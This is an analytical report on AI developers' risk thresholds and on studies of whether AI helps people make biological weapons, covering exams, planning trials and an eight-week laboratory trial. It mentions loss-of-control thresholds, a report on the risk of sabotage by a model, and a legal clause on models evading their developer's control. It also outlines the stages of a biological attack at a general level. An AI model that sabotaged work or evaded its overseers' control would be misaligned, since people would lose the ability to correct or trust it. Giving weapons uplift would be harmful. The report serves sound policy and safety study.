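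### Why Anthropic leaves out cyber attack

Anthropic's February report did not include cyber attack among its four categories, and neither the July policy nor the August report added it. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that cyber incidents and abilities drove many of the changes described in the August report, though that report gave the subject no chapter, rating or threshold.

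Anthropic's policy seems to leave out cyber attacks because it is about the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Mowshowitz reads the argument as saying that a cyber attack is not catastrophic enough on its own. He understands this but finds the omission odd "even now", and thinks companies have to deal with the risk in practice. Amodei ranks cyber attacks below biological ones for a similar reason. OpenAI counts economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars as severe, so a cyber attack can meet its threshold without killing anyone.

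Anthropic does test for cyber abilities and restrict them. The Opus 5 system card has a chapter on these abilities, which covers five sets of capability tests and further tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. But Anthropic has set no threshold for them, so it has not committed in advance to any particular response when a model reaches a given level of skill.

### Why structural risks have no threshold

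None of these frameworks sets a threshold for mass unemployment, a race between companies or people's dependence on AI advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A structural risk may be plausible and severe, but testing a model won't measure it, because the same chatbot changes a country far more if every ministry uses it than if hardly anyone does. Its effects may also build up over years, without a single moment when the harm begins.

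A threshold also needs a remedy the developer can apply. If one company refused to sell to employers who planned to replace their staff, the employers could buy from a competitor.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest, because one of its stated concerns is the global balance of power. But the company measures the speed of AI research, which it can observe internally. The policy also recommends that developers with such powerful models be able to stop their employees from misusing them, "up to and including the company’s CEO". That would address one of the possible tyrants on Amodei's list, the AI companies themselves, but Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

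### Thresholds in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk in numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

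- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The harm required is far smaller than in the companies' own documents. OpenAI's figure for economic damage is at least a hundred times higher. The cyber clause is narrow, however. It doesn't cover a billion-dollar hack if a gang closely directs the model throughout.

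SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds and to comply with it. The law itself sets no limit on a model's abilities. Developers may change their framework if they publish the new version with a justification. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why SB 53 resembles what companies were already doing.

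The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that its signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They define their own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets such rules, and the framework's description of cyber offence follows the code's almost word for word. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and it states in its voluntary policy that it does not adopt California's definition of catastrophic risk there.

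| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1, CB-2 | High, Critical | One level | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Under study, no threshold | Same level as above | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack | No | High, Critical | One level | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
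| Misalignment or loss of control | One threshold | Under study, no threshold | Two exploratory levels | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High, Critical | Two levels | No | Not as a separate risk |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | One level | No | Yes |

### Companies as their own judges

The developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the threshold afterwards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded in April 2025 that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment". The framework contained almost nothing about the tests, and OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

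Developers can change their thresholds, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its policy had included a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this conclusion required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new one has no threshold for entry-level research and dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it did not think the model had crossed the threshold that required one.

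Mowshowitz predicts that companies will keep rewriting thresholds when crossing them looks harmless, and will keep treating obviously dangerous models as if they had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He would still like them to honour thresholds even when they believe a crossing should not count, because people rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons to discount it.

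Outsiders have also criticised these judgments. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR thought a survey about the use of the model was weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. By August, Anthropic itself was less confident about a new internal model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

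Anthropic replies that nobody knows enough yet to fix the details in advance. Tests chosen years earlier may miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and the company found its old lists of required safeguards too rigid. It now prefers to make a reasoned argument that a model is safe, though it agrees that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose arguments are adequate.

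This justifies changing the tests more than it justifies changing the thresholds. A test goes out of date once models can pass it, but a model that can replace a rare weapons specialist will be as dangerous in five years as it is now unless defences improve.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on each risk report. The board must approve changes to the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve any report whose case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already impose. Outside review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. The trust has been able to demand an outside review since April 2026, but it had not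 asked for a review of the August report when Anthropic published it.

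## The steps to a biological attack and where AI could help

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, both depend on an account of how someone would carry out a biological attack and what has stopped people so far. In outline, an attacker has to want to kill a great many people, plan the attack, acquire the materials, produce the weapon and release it. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic notes in its February 2026 Risk Report that such attacks have been rare and caused few casualties.

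Whether AI changes this depends on what the attackers lacked. A chatbot can supply missing information, but it is much less clear that it can make up for inexperience with lab work, broken equipment or a team that can't work together in secret.

### From intent to release

Very few people want to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don’t want to do terrorism" because they are busy with their lives. Manheim adds, much as Amodei does, that those who do want to rarely have the expertise and resources. AI might still affect motivation, even though information is not the main limit at this stage. In a podcast by the American think tank RAND (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra included motivational barriers among those that AI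 could lower. For instance, an encouraging assistant could make an attack look feasible to someone who thinks it is hopeless and might otherwise never start.

AI helps most with planning, which is limited by information. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera expects a language model to find obscure details and connect ideas from different disciplines faster than any literature search. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between asking a question and getting everything put together, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Sceptics had argued that a search engine could find the same material. Digi24 described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no scientific training took less than an hour to get chatbots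 to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers stressed that the students could not necessarily have made any of them.

Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich considers acquiring the materials one of the most important obstacles to a biological attack. He told The Guardian, as Digi24 reported, that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but would have nowhere to get the uranium. He thinks AI would add little for someone who already had the materials and facilities for a biological weapon.

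Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same comparison. It left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its report because a lack of materials limits their development, and it thinks knowledge can speed up the development of biological weapons far more. One weakness in Pačesa's analogy is that organisms, unlike uranium, reproduce. Laboratories can also order genetic material from suppliers, which is why the letter to Congress focused on those suppliers.

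Production takes skill and equipment, and Olvera thinks most amateurs would fail at this step. Biological materials spoil, and scientists don't always publish how much delay or error a given organism will tolerate. Equipment drifts and breaks. People working in a secret laboratory can't risk calling a technician, as an ordinary laboratory would, and they may have no colleagues to notice when something looks wrong. The work also takes organisation, because several people may have to cooperate for months without quitting, telling anyone or making themselves ill.

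Releasing the agent is a separate engineering problem. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, lists it among the obstacles that remain however much information an attacker has. Release is also hard to rehearse, because any realistic test could reveal the attackers or infect them.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the chances for each step multiplied together. Suppose an attack takes five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. These steps need not match the five stages above, since production alone might involve several. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

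| Case | Calculation | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 50% chance | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | About 3% |
| AI makes one step certain and the other four stay at 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | About 6% |
| AI raises every step to 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | About 17% |

An AI assistant that helped a little with every step would multiply the attacker's chance of success by more than five, while one that planned perfectly but was useless for everything else would only double it.

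The steps in a real attack are unlikely to be equally hard, which makes the bottleneck matter even more. If an attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 1% chance of completing the fifth, the attack succeeds about 0.7% of the time. Making the four easy steps certain raises that only to 1%. Raising the hard step to 50% instead raises it to about 33%. So a model could do very well on tests of the four easy steps and hardly change the danger, while a modest improvement at the hard step could change it a great deal.

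Olvera makes a similar calculation with seven steps at 50% each, which gives less than a 1% chance of success. She concludes that even if a language model helps with some of the steps, an unskilled attacker's odds will remain extremely low. That is right if it helps with only some of them, but if AI raised all seven steps to 70%, the chance of success would rise from about 0.8% to about 8%. The number of steps is therefore good protection against an AI that can only help with planning, but much less so if the AI helps throughout.

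The calculation also assumes that an attacker tries each step only once. An attacker who could try every step twice, with independent results, would have a 75% chance at each and about a 24% chance overall. Patience and avoiding detection can therefore matter as much as skill. The risk also depends on how many people try. At 3% each, a hundred attempts would produce three successes on average, so much of the protection comes from how few people want to carry out such an attack.

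### Three kinds of attacker

Anthropic's first biological threat model, in which AI could raise novices "to the level of experts", concerns the person with basic training described in CB-1. Such a person lacks nearly everything an attack requires except motive, so help with one stage would leave the others as hard as before. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, but it is not confident about how much that would help.

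In Anthropic's second threat model, a well-funded team of experts tries to develop a new weapon. AI would act more like a group of world-class specialists who propose ideas, design experiments and help improve the results. The threat would become real only if somebody with resources violated international agreements by trying, the project succeeded, and the weapon got out, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each of these events plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It includes the threat because the damage could be so large.

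Lentzos thinks AI amplifies the expertise such a team already has but does not remove the need for it. The specialists cited by Digi24 consider this a more immediate danger than an amateur with a chatbot. The odds support their view, since a beginner who gets better at planning still has a very poor chance of success at several steps, while a competent team may lack only one or two things. A world-leading specialist has less to gain, at least in their own field, so AI may most help people with intermediate expertise.

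Anthropic's later findings are consistent with this. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can make experts considerably more effective before it can replace the rarest experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that Anthropic's case rested mostly on the model's failure to offer strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

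A state already has laboratories, trained staff and legal ways to buy equipment, so it faces the lowest obstacles at the middle stages. Anthropic puts secret state programmes under its second threat model too, but unlike a private team, a state can fail and start again for years. It also has reasons for restraint that a terrorist may not have, since a contagious disease could spread to its own people and an enemy could retaliate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive chemical or biological programmes. Anthropic adds that capable models could speed these programmes up. That would matter even if no government ordered an attack, because a laboratory that makes more dangerous organisms can also leak them.

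Specialists don't agree on which of these attackers AI helps most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier to entry for less-skilled people and states, which is closer to Amodei's view than to Lentzos's.

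All these attackers are human. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### Why pandemics rank above chemical attacks

Within its chemical and biological category, Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic, mainly because of the scale of the harm. COVID-19 caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, according to one of the sources it cites. An infected person can infect others, while a chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches. Anthropic expects that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to catch them.

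Anthropic also puts biology above chemical attack because it thinks knowledge, skill and automation are bottlenecks in biology that AI could ease, so more of the resulting harm would be attributable to AI. It doubts that AI would help defenders keep up with biological threats as it might with cyber attacks, and it expects little or no warning. The experts in the survey that Bettelheim and Owens describe also put biological threats capable of causing a pandemic above chemical attack.

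This ranking is less obvious than it sounds. Terrorists have done more damage with chemicals than with germs, and one of Anthropic's criteria is to give lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Anthropic's reason is that AI could remove bottlenecks of knowledge and skill. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on how much of the necessary skill people can actually learn from a model.

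### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. People who think the need for it protects the world from biological terrorism often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. The cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. It released biological material several times, but investigators know of no deaths from those attempts. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people when its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

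Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University interviewed people who had worked on governments' Cold War weapons programmes and similarly found that practical experience had been essential even there. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she also argues that the way a programme is organised can hold it back. Scientists learn from colleagues who have already made the same mistake, and a secretive programme that keeps its people apart prevents this. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examines a 2002 experiment in which scientists built a virus from its published genetic sequence, and finds that it depended on hands-on skill that the published method did not convey.

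Both books appeared before modern chatbots. A newer counterargument is that language models can now do some of what an experienced colleague does, such as telling a beginner what probably went wrong in a failed experiment and what to change. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about such problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

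Those scores weaken the older argument, because if a model can answer such questions in writing, at least some of the knowledge was never strictly tacit, only scattered and hard to find. But the test questions describe the problem, which a beginner in the lab would first have to notice. In a separate trial, novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, far below what models scored alone.

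In *Bio hazards*, Ouagrham-Gormley gives a plausible reason for such gaps, which is that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. An expert given ten suggestions can discard the silly ones, but a beginner may spend a month on one of them. The first randomised trial in a real laboratory found no significant uplift for beginners, though it used models from mid-2025.

Aum's failure with biological weapons leaves it unclear how much AI advice would help an attacker. At least once, the cult seems to have sprayed a harmless strain over a Tokyo neighbourhood, an error that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. This suggests that the cult lacked good advice, which a chatbot can offer. But it was also a rigid organisation whose members pursued their leader's enthusiasms, and better advice wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

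Anthropic says it can't tell how useful Claude would be to an attacker over a months-long project, partly because experts disagree about tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge still looks like a serious obstacle for a beginner working alone. It is a weaker obstacle for a group that includes someone with good laboratory skills, because that person can judge the model's advice and use it to fill gaps in neighbouring fields.

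### Biological design tools

So far we have discussed language models, which learn mostly from text. Lalitha Sundaram, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, wants people to specify which kind of AI they mean, partly so that they stop giving AI "near-magical qualities". The other kind that matters here is the biological design tool, which learns from DNA, RNA or protein data and predicts how molecules behave or proposes new ones. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

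A chatbot can explain a subject to someone who doesn't know it. A design tool requires a user who already knows what to ask for and can test the answer in a laboratory, so at present it is more useful to an expert team or a state than to a beginner. That could change if language models learn to run design tools well for people who don't understand them. Hindustan Times reports that even a relatively lightweight model can design new viruses that infect bacteria if trained on detailed enough biological data, so watching only the companies with the biggest computers would miss some design tools.

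Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on biological risk so far but that specialised models could change this, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a New York Times analysis. Earlier in 2026, researchers from several universities warned that existing tools can redesign parts of a virus and forecast how pathogens evolve, as Bettelheim and Owens report. The researchers also complained that developers often release new tools without basic safety assessments.

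Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn from genomes roughly as a language model learns from text. The scientists built and tested the designs, and sixteen of them infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The team first posted the results in September 2025, and in August 2026 press reports described this as the first time that generative AI had composed a complete, functional genome.

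The study showed that a model can produce a whole genome, in which many parts have to work together, and that the result can be a working virus unlike any known in nature. Until then, it was reasonable to doubt that this was possible. The work might also lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant bacterial infections.

These phages infect bacteria, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so the study did not show that AI can design a virus that harms people. The scientists started from a known phage, and most of the nearly 300 designs they tested did not work. They were also experts in a well-equipped laboratory, so the study provides little evidence of what a beginner could do.

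Testing may be the biggest difference between designing a phage and making a human disease worse. A phage researcher can find out quickly and safely whether a design kills bacteria. Someone trying to make a human disease worse has no comparable test, because results in a dish don't establish how an infection will behave in people or spread among them. Olvera cites the microbiologist Michael Montague, who considers designing a virus harder than rocketry. Engineers can usually tell which part broke in a failed rocket test, but someone whose organism fails may not know whether the next attempt will be any closer to working.

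Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, is more worried about the long run. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026), he rejected the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. He argued that people have made materials far stronger than any in nature and could also make worse pathogens. This is a good reason not to treat past pandemics as an upper limit. But engineers could test those materials as often as they liked, so the comparison doesn't answer Montague's point.

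For the next few years, the more plausible danger is that people will use AI to alter existing viruses. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change some properties of known viruses, but that the tools can't invent wholly new viruses or replace the supplies needed to make them. In protein design, a related task, the largest recent gain has been in the share of designs that work. With fewer failed experiments for each success, the work is cheaper and within reach of smaller teams. The researcher therefore mainly recommends that countries get better at stopping pandemics of the viruses they already know.

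## Tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

A direct test of whether AI helps people make biological weapons would require asking people to make them, so researchers use substitutes. The cheapest is a written exam for the model, and the most expensive so far put 153 beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks. AI tends to perform less impressively as the tests get closer to real laboratory work. Models now outscore virologists on exams, but beginners who used AI in the laboratory completed the main tasks no more often than those who had only the internet.

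### Exams for the models

Many developers use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam on which experts averaged about 22% and the latest models score between 55% and 61%. Each question has four to ten statements, and a candidate has to pick every true one and no false ones. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but couldn't ask a colleague or an AI. Anthropic reports a score of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February 2026.

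The expert score of 22% is low largely because the marking is all-or-nothing. An expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get a whole six-statement question right only about 22% of the time (0.78 to the sixth power). By the same calculation, a model that scores 48% judges about 89% of the statements correctly. The model is still well ahead, but it doesn't know twice as much virology as the expert.

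Models were already ahead in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026). All the Claude models that Anthropic assessed in February beat the human baseline, so the company now reports this test only to show the trend.

Models have also improved quickly on other exams. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes questions on reading scientific figures, understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning how to copy pieces of DNA. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored below the human baseline in all four areas, but Opus 4.6, released nine months later, scored above it in all of them.

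Anthropic also gives its models longer virology tasks, in which they have to design a whole sequence of laboratory work. It had set a score of 0.8 on these tasks as a sign that a model might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave each model five attempts, and on one task Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.64. Allowing five attempts is sensible in a safety test because an attacker can also ask five times, but the attacker then has to recognise which answer is good.

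### Exams for people with a chatbot

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave exams like these to people instead. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long computing task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

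Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect that made accuracy about 3.4 times as high. They describe beginners as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which overstates the gain because that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI, which rose roughly fourfold, from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to about one for every five.

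On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI did slightly better than experts without it.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.1% |
| Beginners with AI | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

The beginners also did worse than Sonnet 3.7 did on its own. It was one of the models they could use, so they would probably have scored higher by copying its answers. They had to choose between their own judgement and the advice of several models, and they were bad at telling when they were right. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were correct only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI.

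AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task, on which the group with AI scored 0.53 and the group without it 0.58. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they gave everybody the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of how AI helps with such tasks may be by finding the right source. That is only a guess, because the researchers also left out part of the participants' instructions by mistake.

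The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people did the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary beginner. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but the researchers inferred this mostly from what people happened to write in their answers, and some may have been refused without mentioning it.

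### A plan on paper

Planning an attack is very different from answering exam questions. In January 2024, OpenAI tested something closer to planning, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. RAND published a similar exercise that year and also found no significant difference between plans people wrote with a chatbot and those they wrote without one.

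Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025. It gave participants two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Claude, while other participants used versions of Claude without safeguards. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The control group averaged 25%, participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 percentage points), and those with the weaker Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11).

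Anthropic measures uplift by dividing the score with Claude by the score without it. The published ratios are 2.53 for Opus 4 (63 ÷ 25) and 1.70 for Sonnet 4 (42 ÷ 25). They differ slightly from the ratios of the rounded scores shown here, presumably because Anthropic calculated them before rounding.

Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards. Since the control group averaged 25%, participants using a model would have to average 70% to reach it. Participants using Opus 4 averaged less than that, but the margin of error runs from 50% to 76%, so the true figure could have been above or below 70%. For Sonnet 4, the margin of error stops at 53%, well below the threshold. These results match Anthropic's decision at the time that it could rule out the need for stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

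The ratio depends heavily on the control group. If better search engines had raised the control group to 50%, the same 63% would have counted as an uplift of only 1.26, although the plans written with Claude would have been just as good. The problem is worse in small trials, where a few unusually weak or strong people in the control group can shift every ratio. Zhang and colleagues criticize some earlier uplift studies for having only eight to ten participants.

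A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success, because the marking scheme gives credit for the correct parts of a plan even if a single mistake elsewhere would stop a real attack. Anthropic reports that every participant made critical failures, meaning mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

Anthropic didn't repeat this trial for Opus 4.6. It keeps the expensive human trials for weaker models, where it needs to find out whether basic safeguards are enough, and gives its most capable models stronger safeguards anyway. That is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, but it means the 63% figure is for a model from May 2025.

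Opus 4.6 went through other human trials, according to Anthropic's system card, including one on writing virology protocols and testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives some results from the protocol trial. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview did best, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, so either the results are noisy or progress is uneven.

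### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these tests involve laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial that does. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

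From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and the participants had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

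The group with AI could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers (separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers) that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and shuffled them so that the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

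The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, and the experts and professional forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. So Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence against the enormous effect some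 people feared, but poor evidence that AI made no difference.

The individual tasks show signs of some benefit from AI. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

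Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI cuts the chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62. They also estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

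A 1.4-fold gain at each step could matter a lot in a long chain, since over three independent steps it would multiply the chance of success by about 2.7. But the same model's estimate for the whole three-task sequence is only a 1.32-fold gain, again with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect, so the gains in this trial did not compound like that.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio funded the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board and was consulted on the design, but Hong and colleagues say neither had authority over it. The researchers publicly registered the main comparison before they started, so that nobody could later replace it with a more favorable one.

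### Why beginners got so little from it

One explanation, which some of the evidence supports, is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. People with AI also became less confident in it between weeks two and eight, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

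But the results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as keeping everything sterile and judging cells by eye. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. Assembling DNA went much worse, although it depends more on choosing the right sequences and ingredients, which is knowledge that a model can put in writing. The models often got these wrong. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones.

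Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner has little chance of noticing such errors. People who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also show that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

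The laboratory trial is an unreliable guide to current models, mainly because better advice might have helped more beginners succeed. Better models would have made little difference if beginners had failed only because they lacked manual skill, but bad advice may have been part of the cause. The trial mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They also expect beginners to get better at using AI as it becomes more familiar.

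Still, better advice in a transcript does not prove that an experiment would succeed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or one with experienced biologists. The second gap may matter more, because experienced biologists can judge a model's advice and so could gain more from it than the beginners did.

### How the results fit together

The tests give such different results partly because they measure different things. An exam given to a model alone measures what information the model can provide. When a beginner takes the same exam with a chatbot, some of that information is lost, because people ask the wrong questions or reject the right answers. More is lost when the beginner has to turn the answers into physical work.

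| Test | Without AI | With AI | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | Any practical work |
| Two-day plan with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | Carrying out the plan |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | The other laboratory tasks |
| Three laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | Obtaining materials, secrecy and release |

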